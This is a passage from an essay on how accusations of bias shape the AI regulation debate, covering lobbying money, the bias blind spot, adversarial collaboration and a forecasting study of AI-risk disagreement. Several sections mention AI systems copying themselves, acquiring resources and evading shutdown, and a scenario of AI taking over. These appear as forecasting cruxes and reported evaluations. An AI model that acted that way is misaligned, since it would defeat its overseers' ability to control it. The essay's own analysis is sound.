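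The last accusation is regulatory capture, which Sacks made when Amodei published his outline for a law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks as writing, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." He added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If audits cost $5 million a year, for example, they would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a company with $10 million. A large company can therefore come out ahead by supporting a rule that costs it money, if the rule hurts its rivals more.

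Erickson's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. He also contrasts audits with product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes. Liability grows with the harm, so it would cost a large AI company a great deal. In his September essay, Amodei asked for audits but did not mention liability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had made a similar argument a few days earlier, telling the companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". The November outline addresses part of this criticism by leaving companies open to lawsuits even if they comply.

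Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs to keep its place in a market with few competitors unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. This may be true of Anthropic today, but it cannot explain how Amodei first came to worry about AI, because he was working on its risks by 2016, long before he had the company to protect. His interest in protecting it could still make him slower to notice if he was wrong.

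### The case against critics

Critics of regulation often make money from the AI development that the rules would slow down. Many employees of AI companies receive part of their pay in shares, whose value could fall if a government blocked the company's next model. Investors may have much more at stake, and some have spent heavily on politics.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI political committees spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and began with around $100 million. Its main donors include Andreessen and Horowitz, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress.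 If a tobacco company had spent money to defeat the author of a smoking ban, most people would have assumed it was protecting its profits.

But the $79 million also includes the advocates' money. Public First, the network that Anthropic supports, spent about $15 million to help Bores, nearly twice what his opponents spent to stop him, and he still lost. Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic's larger gifts went to a related nonprofit, on the condition that it not spend them on elections.

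Donors' beliefs are also hard to infer from their donations. VandeHei and Allen report that on the day Amodei published his outline, Brockman and Altman published a memo calling for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Brockman may have changed his mind since he gave to Leading the Future, or he may want a few strict limits and light rules for everything else.

Critics can have an identity to protect as well. Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) describes deaths that AI could have prevented if it had not been slowed down as a form of murder. Anyone who has said this in public, or built friendships around agreeing with it, would find it painful to learn that slowing AI had saved lives. The advocate who has spent ten years warning about AI is in a similar position.

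Critics who argue full time may also look more biased than ordinary skeptics. People who think AI could end humanity have an obvious reason to spend years writing about it, while people who think this is nonsense usually ignore the subject. The skeptics who do write long rebuttals are therefore more likely to have another reason, such as money, party politics or dislike of the people they are answering, and their articles may be angrier or sloppier as a result. This difference in who chooses to write would exist whether or not the danger was real.

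### Accusing one's own side

Some people make these accusations against their allies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants the government to regulate AI but warns against leaving the job to Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), who fears that AI may end in disaster, judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Gyges also wants real regulation, and objects to METR's role inside Anthropic because he thinks it could take the place of a regulator with legal powers.

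Sacks and Gyges have similar suspicions about Anthropic but draw opposite conclusions. Sacks wants no approval process, while Gyges wants oversight that companies cannot opt out of. Even if both are right about Anthropic's motives, no one can infer from those motives how strict a law should be.

In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, who are academics themselves, argue that professors, writers and artists accept weak arguments against AI because they feel threatened by it. They repeat the psychologist Paul Bloom's joke that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Kumar and colleagues are equally suspicious of people who sell AI. The essay criticizes people who condemn AI itself, though many of them also want strict rules.

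Critics of regulation seem to make similar admissions less often. A few people who doubt that AI will cause human extinction have admitted that they enjoy debunking the idea or dislike some of its best-known supporters, but these doubters do not necessarily oppose regulation.

### Why the other side looks biased

People see bias more easily in others than in themselves. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, after a 2002 paper of that name by Pronin, Lin and Ross. The researchers gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, including taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, reading new information in a way that suits one's existing views, and thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. The descriptions used neutral words such as "tendency". Students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias, from 1 (not at all)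 to 9 (strongly). On average, they gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

Stanford students might be less biased than most people, so the researchers asked 30 students in a later class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, but on average the students still gave themselves 5.05 and the average classmate 5.85. If everyone had judged accurately, the two averages would have matched. In a third survey, 76 travelers at San Francisco's airport also claimed to be less biased than the other people flying that day.

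The students admitted to some bias, with both self-ratings slightly above the middle of the scale, but they thought other people were more biased. When they compared themselves with classmates, the difference was clear for only four of the eight biases, and slanted reading of new information was not one of them. People may be fairer to opponents they know personally than to strangers. If so, meeting more often would lead the AI camps to judge each other more kindly, but the surveys did not test this.

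Students did not think they were less prone than their classmates to procrastination or fear of public speaking. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people notice those failings in themselves but do not notice their biases. One explanation for the blind spot, reviewed in Pronin (2006), is that people judge their own bias by examining their thoughts. An advocate who does this finds only her reasons, which seem good to her. She cannot examine a critic's thoughts, so she judges his bias by what he stands to gain.

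Telling people about a bias may not help much. In another study by Pronin and colleagues, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read an explanation of how that bias could have affected them. They still insisted that their ratings were accurate.

Intelligence doesn't seem to help either. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested this in 2012 in two studies, the first with 482 undergraduates. The blind spot was no smaller among the more able students, and if anything slightly larger. Students who saw their own biases more clearly were no better at avoiding them. However, The Skeptic's Dictionary notes that, according to the same paper, more sophisticated thinkers are less prone to most of the biases themselves. A clever engineer who thinks she is less biased than her opponents may be right about some biases, but her confidence is not evidence that she is.

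*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) describes two experiments with more than 1,000 people, which again found the blind spot. The best-fitting explanation was that it comes largely from how people interpret researchers' questions, and less from a real inability to see their own biases.

The belief that opponents are biased can also make a dispute worse. In *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, Kennedy and Pronin (2008) found that people see those who disagree with them as biased. Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes studies in which participants disagreed to varying degrees with a position taken at a university. The more biased an opponent seems, the less useful it seems to reason with him. Kennedy and Pronin found that this perception of bias accounted statistically for people's preference for aggressive responses over cooperative ones.

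That alone would not prove that perceiving bias caused the aggression, since people who feel strongly might be quicker both to suspect bias and to fight. So Kennedy and Pronin also prompted some participants to see an adversary as biased, and those participants responded more aggressively. Their aggression made them look more biased to others and less deserving of cooperation. Kennedy and Pronin call this a "bias-perception conflict spiral".

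If the same thing happens between the AI camps, a critic who calls a researcher's resignation "orchestrated" makes advocates angry and less willing to talk to him, and he takes their anger as confirmation of his opinion of them. A true accusation could do as much damage as a false one. This is a reason to accuse people of bias rarely, but not to ignore their interests.

### When an interest should count

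A person's motive for making a claim does not make the claim false. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this about their own accusation, noting that rejecting an argument because of its source is the genetic fallacy. Whether Sacks's argument about fixed costs is sound, for example, does not depend on his motives, and a reader who can check an argument can ignore who made it.

Interests matter more when the reader has to take someone's word. A workable rule is to ask whether the speaker would probably have said the same thing if it were false. If she would, and nobody without her interest can check the claim, her word should not make the reader think it more or less likely to be true. For example, if a company would call its model safe either way, and nobody independent can check, its statement is not evidence that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

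By the same rule, a statement deserves extra weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Employees who own shares have a financial reason to believe the opposite. They may also have a motive to sound worried, if their colleagues' approval depends on it, but their view is still better evidence than the same statement from a campaigner.

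An interest can also affect which true facts a person mentions. Suppose ten equally good studies have tested a rule, and five found that it worked while five found that it did not. If each study should multiply or divide the odds that the rule works by 3, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, all ten together leave the odds unchanged. But a lobbyist who shows a reader only the five favorable studies multiplies the odds by 243 without saying anything false. Kumar and colleagues note that critics of AI often say a chatbot query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search, but leave out that both amounts are tiny. By their figures, a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for about 14 tonnes. When someone with an interest in the outcome presents evidence that can be checked, it is usually more useful to look for omissions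 than to doubt the evidence itself.

On the advocates' side, suppose METR reports that a new Anthropic model is safe enough to use inside the company. Outsiders cannot fully check this. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. METR's staff have friends at Anthropic, and Anthropic can end their access, but METR's reputation depends on finding real dangers. It would probably not call a plainly dangerous model safe, though it might soften a doubtful verdict. A reader should therefore give the report some weight, but less than a government inspector's.

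If METR reported that an Anthropic model was dangerous, its ties to Anthropic would be a reason to trust the report more. A skeptic could still object that people who join METR expect to find danger, so readers need to know the claim before they can tell which way an interest would bias it. Different funding would make this easier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

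On the critics' side, Sacks has spent much of his career as a technology investor, so he has a reason to dislike rules that slow the industry. But readers can check his argument about fixed costs without trusting him, because anyone can read in the outline whom it would cover. It covers frontier models, which a small company with a custom model does not build. Companies just behind the leaders have more reason to worry, and Erickson singles out Meta, which gives its models away. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those people can download and alter, so a later law could reach further. Regardless of who makes it, the argument is therefore weak against this outline but stronger against laws that might follow.

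Sacks also claims that the plan is an obvious attempt at regulatory capture. Outsiders cannot check this claim about Amodei's motives, and Sacks would probably have made it whatever those motives were. The same is true of Amodei's assurance in the outline that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, at least until someone outside the company can total the amounts, so neither statement should change a reader's opinion of Amodei.

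## Adversarial collaboration

Accusing an opponent of bias rarely changes their mind, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the accusation is true. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together, agree beforehand on what each result would mean, and publish it under all their names. This can work even if every participant is biased, because each only has to notice the other side's bias, which people do readily.

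Psychologists first used the method on their own disputes, and the Forecasting Research Institute later used it on AI risk. Half the participants in that project were AI safety researchers or others worried about AI, so they resemble the advocates more closely than anyone in the experiments described so far. The other half doubted that AI would destroy humanity, but the project did not select them for opposing regulation.

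### The Linda dispute

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) presented adversarial collaboration as new. The journal soon printed an *Erratum* (2001) because the psychologist Edwin Locke had told the three researchers that he and two "antagonists", Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, had already done something similar.

The dispute was about a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who worried about discrimination as a student. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had argued that people make this mistake because Linda resembles a feminist. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some people read "and" loosely, as in "we invited friends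 and colleagues", which includes people who are only one of the two.

Hertwig proposed a less ambiguous phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that the mistake would disappear, but Kahneman disagreed. Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | Hertwig's phrase |
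|---|---|---|
| Designed jointly, with one unrelated job to estimate as well | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| Proposed by Hertwig, with nothing else to estimate | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Proposed by Kahneman, with five other items to rank first | 14.3 | 22.8 |

The mistake appeared in the first and third experiments, as Kahneman had expected, but disappeared in the second, which surprised him completely. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people avoid it under some conditions, but they still disagreed about why.

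A larger study by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, which repeated the experiment with 1,032 people, did more to settle the matter. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalog of replications, the Linda results fitted Kahneman and Tversky's explanation and did not support Hertwig's. The mistake did not appear for a second character, James.

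### What each step guards against

Mellers and colleagues turned their experience into a list of suggestions. The table lists the main steps, plus one from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report on the AI project. In it, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues expect each side to show that it can describe the other's view fairly.

| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Each side describes the other's view until the other accepts the description | Arguing with a caricature |
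| The two sides agree on a test | Choosing definitions and methods that protect a favorite theory |
| Each side records its predictions, and how it would interpret a result that contradicted them | Explaining away an unwelcome result |
| Each side may propose one more study | Dismissing the first test as unfair, or running tests until one gives the right answer |
| A neutral arbiter keeps the data and settles disputes | Analyzing the data selectively, or burying them |
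| Everyone signs one article, with separate discussions of a fixed length | Reporting only the welcome results |

The second step stops researchers from picking definitions that protect their theory, which preregistration can't do. *Keep your enemies close*, a paper by Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues, points out that researchers can pick such definitions while following every rule of open science. An advocate of AI testing could define a "serious problem" so broadly that every test finds one, and a critic could define it so narrowly that none does. Neither can do this if they have to agree on a definition.

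Recording predictions guards against the selective scrutiny that Lord and his colleagues looked for in their death penalty study. Someone who has called a method fair finds it harder to fault it later. The arbiter can also publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate, so neither side can suppress a result by withdrawing.

### Nobody admits defeat

The steps of an adversarial collaboration do not control how people interpret its result. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Five thought their opponent had not changed position enough. None said the results favored the opponent's position over their own.

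Isch and colleagues surveyed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, and 27 of the 29 respondents said they would do it again. This figure may overstate support for the method. The team had contacted 87 people, and researchers whose theories did badly may have ignored the survey. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, and two of the team, Tetlock and Clark, are prominent supporters of the method. Isch and colleagues also suggest that motivated reasoning may survive even in a study designed to control it, though the collaborations may simply have produced mixed results, as the one on the Linda problem did.

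The best-known recent collaboration tested two theories of consciousness and published its results in *Nature* in 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes aware of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with a burst of activity that involves the front of the brain. Under integrated information theory, awareness arises mainly toward the back of the brain, and areas there should stay synchronized for as long as the person sees the thing. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions before a group of laboratories recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images.

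Both theories got some predictions right and some wrong. Areas at the back of the brain responded for as long as an image was visible, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronization there that integrated information theory required. The front of the brain carried some information about the images but mostly lacked the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared.

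Leading supporters of both theories kept them. A broad theory makes precise predictions only with extra assumptions, so after a failed prediction a supporter can drop an assumption and keep the theory without necessarily being biased. Participants should therefore write down beforehand which result would make them less confident in the theory itself.

### Eight weeks on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its AI project in April and May 2023, after experts and superforecasters had ended the persuasion tournament far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people. Eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Rosenberg's team expected them to put the chance of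 AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, above 10%.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the project, and its staff recommended or approved the concerned experts.

Participants argued on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. A crux was a question that would be answered by 2030 and whose answer would change someone's estimate for 2100. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

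| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After eight weeks, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower estimate of AI risk than the least worried member of the concerned group. The concerned group's estimate fell by five points, but the drop owed little to the skeptics' arguments. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

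Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long chains of theory. Skeptics knew that the concerned group thought nobody knew how to make AI systems reliably pursue human goals. One skeptic, writing as the other side, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". Some participants still felt misunderstood, so the researchers call this moderate evidence.

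### Scoring a crux

A good crux is a question whose answer matters and is reasonably likely to go either way. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these requirements in a measure called the value of information, which estimates how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove.

Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and that would raise her estimate to 28%. Her two possible future estimates must average out to her present one, so if it does not happen, she has to drop to 15.7%:

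0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

A standard formula measures how uncertain someone is who gives an event probability *p*:

uncertainty = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

The result is zero for someone who is sure and highest at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's figures are:

| | Chance | Her estimate of the risk | Her uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 20% | 0.2173 |
| If AI copies itself and avoids shutdown | 35% | 28% | 0.2575 |
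| If it does not | 65% | 15.7% | 0.1887 |

She would be more uncertain than she is now if it happened and less uncertain if it did not. The last two figures average 0.2128 when weighted by their probabilities, so she can expect the answer to reduce her uncertainty by 0.0045, or about 2%. This is about as large a reduction as the best questions the concerned group found would give, though it may seem small for such alarming news.

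Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much the answer to each question would narrow the gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant, since two people can learn a lot from an answer without moving closer together. The best question on that measure was whether METR, or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. To show how much it would help, they used the median pair of the 121 possible, a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

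| | Chance of that conclusion | Risk estimate now | If METR concludes this | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15.0% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap (percentage points) | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The combined chance is about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues used, the reduction is 5.35%, or 1.2 points.

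### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

Blake's view hardly changes, whatever METR finds. If METR reaches the alarming conclusion, Yael becomes more worried and the two end up further apart. Their views move closer only if METR finds nothing alarming and Yael becomes a little less worried.

Blake is unusually unmoved, since the typical skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding. But that skeptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, so it adds little to the expected change in their estimate. Anyone who is very confident must expect to stay that way. A person at 0.1% can't consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because her possible future estimates must average out to 0.1%.

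In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading models could do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves, such as renting cloud computers, but failed at others. Models have become much more capable since.

Questions about AI rules were no more informative. The typical concerned participant thought there was an 80% chance that the US government would by 2030 require testing of AI systems before deployment, while the typical skeptic put the chance at 10%. Yet the answer had no value as information to the typical member of either group. They may still have thought testing was useful. A government might pass such a law because AI had become frightening, so news of the law could be both reassuring and worrying. These were also ten-minute forecasts, and knowing that a law exists reveals little about whether it works.

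For both groups, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would become much more worried if superforecasters did. Concerned participants would lower their estimates to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved theirs, while the typical skeptic's estimate would not change. This question would push the groups further apart than any other.

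### Worldview, motive or a weak test

Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility that something other than argument drives these beliefs, and cite Kunda's paper on motivated reasoning. Each group's trust in its own experts looks like the pattern Kahan found when people judged scientists. But when people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something, so it is reasonable to pay attention. The researchers think this explanation is more likely than a wish to fit in, but the project could not separate the two.

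Tetlock and his colleagues later suggested motivated reasoning more directly when they wrote up the persuasion tournament. According to an abstract on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, the failure to converge makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, because a forecast for 2100 won't embarrass them any time soon. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. That pattern is also consistent with an honest belief that the danger lies in systems nobody has built yet.

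There is better evidence for a difference in worldview. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out others. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But the typical concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical skeptic by 2450.

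When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in human well-being, the median forecast was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the skeptics. Much of the dispute seems to be about when things might go wrong. Some of this agreement comes from asking a broader question, though, since it is easier to agree that something will go badly within a thousand years than that everyone will die this century.

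With eleven people on each side, the researchers could not reliably rank most of the questions. Some questions were also open to interpretation. One participant wrote that his forecast on the METR question varied "massively" depending on what counted as resisting shutdown. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that meeting one of the criteria would take a team of human engineers.

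The choice of participants also made agreement less likely, because the researchers picked skeptics who had already spent months in a tournament full of arguments about AI risk and still put that risk below 1%.

The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, came out in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Its abstract again reports that neither group changed its long-term estimates and that the groups drew closer as the questions extended to 2500 and beyond. Koçak and colleagues cited this 2023 collaboration in support of their own findings.

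Many skeptics thought even their own low estimates of the danger were too high to ignore, which may be the most useful finding for a dispute over rules. One wrote that governments should respond the same way whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. Apparently, people whose estimates of the danger differ 200-fold can still support the same policy.

### Writing about policy together

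Some opponents in the AI debate have written down what they agree on without running a test together. In October 2024 *TIME* published an article by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to become dangerous soon, and Dean Ball, the critic who had helped AIPI write its joint poll on SB 1047 a month earlier. They called for companies to disclose new capabilities as they develop them, publish their safety arguments and the goals and rules they train their models to follow, and protect whistleblowers.

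In November 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published a longer joint text by five people. Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and may then destroy humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects gradual change. The five agreed, among other things, that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure, and that governments need to be able to track what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that AI that remains well short of human abilities is a normal technology, and that AI that exceeds them across the board would not be. They still disagreed about how soon such systems might arrive.

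These texts give a better idea of which rules could pass than the forecasting project does. California's SB 53 requires some of the measures proposed in the *TIME* article, including protection for whistleblowers. But joint texts don't test either side's views, because the writers choose the points they agree on and can leave out the hardest questions. The *TIME* proposals concern openness and stop well short of the government's power to block a model or the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's outline. People willing to write with an opponent may also be more moderate than the rest of their camp.

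Writing a report together can reduce bias in one respect, because the advocate and the critic each have to get every sentence past someone who wants to find fault with it. Critics who read a report written only by an advocate may suspect that it leaves something out. They have less reason to if another critic helped write it.

### An evening at Harvard

Ordinary audiences change their minds more easily than committed experts. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to a Harvard book talk in March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people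 in AI safety. The audience asked questions at the end.

Of about 180 people there, 89 could be matched across surveys before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

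| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The expert row is based on only two people, so it is weak evidence. The rest of the pattern is consistent with the forecasting project's results, since people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again.

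Kestin and Soares point out that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign of real learning. But a good speaker can make people more confident whether or not he is right. The speaker was one of the two researchers, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and people may have felt some pressure to agree. No opponent made his own case, so this was a talk with hard questions rather than an adversarial collaboration. A fairer version would have an advocate and a critic speak in random order at several events, with a survey after each speaker. Researchers could then see whether newcomers learn from the evidence or just follow whoever spoke last.

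### Language models as go-betweens

Most researchers surveyed by Isch and colleagues found adversarial collaborations harder than ordinary projects, mainly because every choice of method needed a long discussion. Arbiters sometimes had to pause heated meetings or negotiate with each side separately by email.

In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tried using large language models for some of the work of adversarial collaboration. Two groups of researchers had argued in the journal *PNAS* about minority salience, people's tendency to overestimate how many minority faces they see in a display. The models organized the information, structured the debate and proposed experiments for the two sides to consider.

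That division of labor makes sense because the researchers still had to agree on the test. A model can suggest twenty designs in a minute, and either side can reject one without embarrassment. But in a dispute over AI rules, a model from Anthropic or OpenAI would be a poor referee, since its maker has a stake in the outcome. If the two camps used models, they could use several from different companies and let either side veto any suggestion.

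### A collaboration on one rule

In *Assume a can opener*, Clark, Isch and colleagues argue that adversarial collaboration is especially important where policy stakes are high and political feeling discourages free discussion. AI rules fit that description, but a useful test would need a narrower question than whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100.

The third principle in Amodei's outline is a good candidate. It would put outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the factual question is whether they find problems that the staff miss. Some evaluators already have this kind of access, so nobody has to wait for a law. A collaboration could work like this:

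1. By 31 March 2027, three advocates and three critics describe each other's views, agree on what counts as a serious problem, and give a referee their predictions.
2. From April to December, staff at the participating companies give the referee a sealed list of the problems they have found in each new frontier model. Outside evaluators who have not seen the list submit their own.
3. Five engineers, two chosen by each camp and one by the referee, decide which problems are serious without knowing who found them.
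4. By 31 March 2028, everyone publishes one report. It gives the number of models with a serious problem that only the outsiders found, the number of false alarms, and the cost and delay.

Suppose the advocates predict that outsiders will find something serious that staff missed in half of all models, and the critics predict one in ten. With eight models, the results would separate these predictions quite well:

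| Models where only outsiders found a serious problem | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 110 to 1 for the critics' prediction |
| 1 of 8 | 12 to 1 for the critics' prediction |
| 2 of 8 | 1.4 to 1 for the critics' prediction |
| 3 of 8 | 7 to 1 for the advocates' prediction |
| 4 of 8 | 60 to 1 for the advocates' prediction |

Suppose an observer thought that, of the two predictions, the advocates' was 80% likely to be right. If outsiders found nothing, she would lower that estimate to about 4%. Two finds would barely change it, and the participants should accept that possibility in advance.

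The companies that volunteered would probably be the careful ones, and their staff might search harder because they knew outsiders were coming. Both would reduce the number of problems that only outsiders found. But the extra searching would be a benefit of the rule, so the two sides would have to decide beforehand how to count it. They could do this by comparing each company's list with its lists for earlier models.

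Finding a referee would be harder than designing the test. The Forecasting Research Institute has the experience and, according to its *About FRI*, also forecasts the effects of policies. But critics could object that Coefficient Giving paid for the institute's earlier AI project. METR could not be the referee because it might be one of the evaluators. The simplest solution may be two referees, one acceptable to each camp, who must agree on every ruling.

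Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes open debate in universities, advises that adversarial collaboration suits questions that evidence can answer and is less useful when people disagree about values or about what counts as evidence. For example, a libertarian could accept that outside evaluators found serious problems in half the models and still object to the government forcing a private company to give them access to its models. She would then have to defend that objection openly, because she could no longer say that the evaluators find nothing.

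## Pre-mortems, considering the opposite and rewards for accuracy

An adversarial collaboration needs a willing opponent, a referee and months of work, so a legislator who votes in a few days needs something quicker. The best-known quick remedy is the pre-mortem, in which a group assumes its plan has already failed and writes down why. Other quick remedies include imagining that a study had found the opposite result, hiding the name of a proposal's sponsor, warning readers about bias, paying for correct answers, and making people explain their reasoning to an audience whose views they don't know.

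Researchers have tested most of these methods on students or members of the public, and the pre-mortem on auditors and engineers as well. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on safety advocates or critics of regulation.

### How a pre-mortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein thought that projects often fail because people who see a weakness keep quiet about it while the team is still planning. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described a short exercise to draw them out:

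1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. She announces that the plan went ahead and failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally be too tactful to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going until the list is complete.
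5. Afterward, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein gives the example of a team preparing software for planning military air campaigns. In the pre-mortem, a member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops people used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut.

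In an ordinary meeting, someone with doubts has to argue that the plan might fail, in front of colleagues who have worked hard on it. In a pre-mortem, the leader has already said that the plan failed, so nobody has to make that case, and the person who explains the failure best looks clever. McDermott (2023), who attended one of Klein's early sessions as a new graduate, remembers feeling pressure to show that she belonged by saying something insightful. The wish to fit in usually keeps people quiet, but in this session it led her to look for flaws.

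For half an hour, a pre-mortem therefore gives everyone the same new directional goal, explaining a failure, rather than an accuracy goal. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, people took different things from the same information depending on which side they had to argue, which suggests why this might work. The shared goal also makes the resulting list one-sided. A group could write a persuasive list of reasons why an excellent plan would fail, so a long list is no evidence that the plan will fail.

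### The 30% claim

Articles often say that pre-mortems make people 30% better at predicting what will go wrong. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%, and credited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

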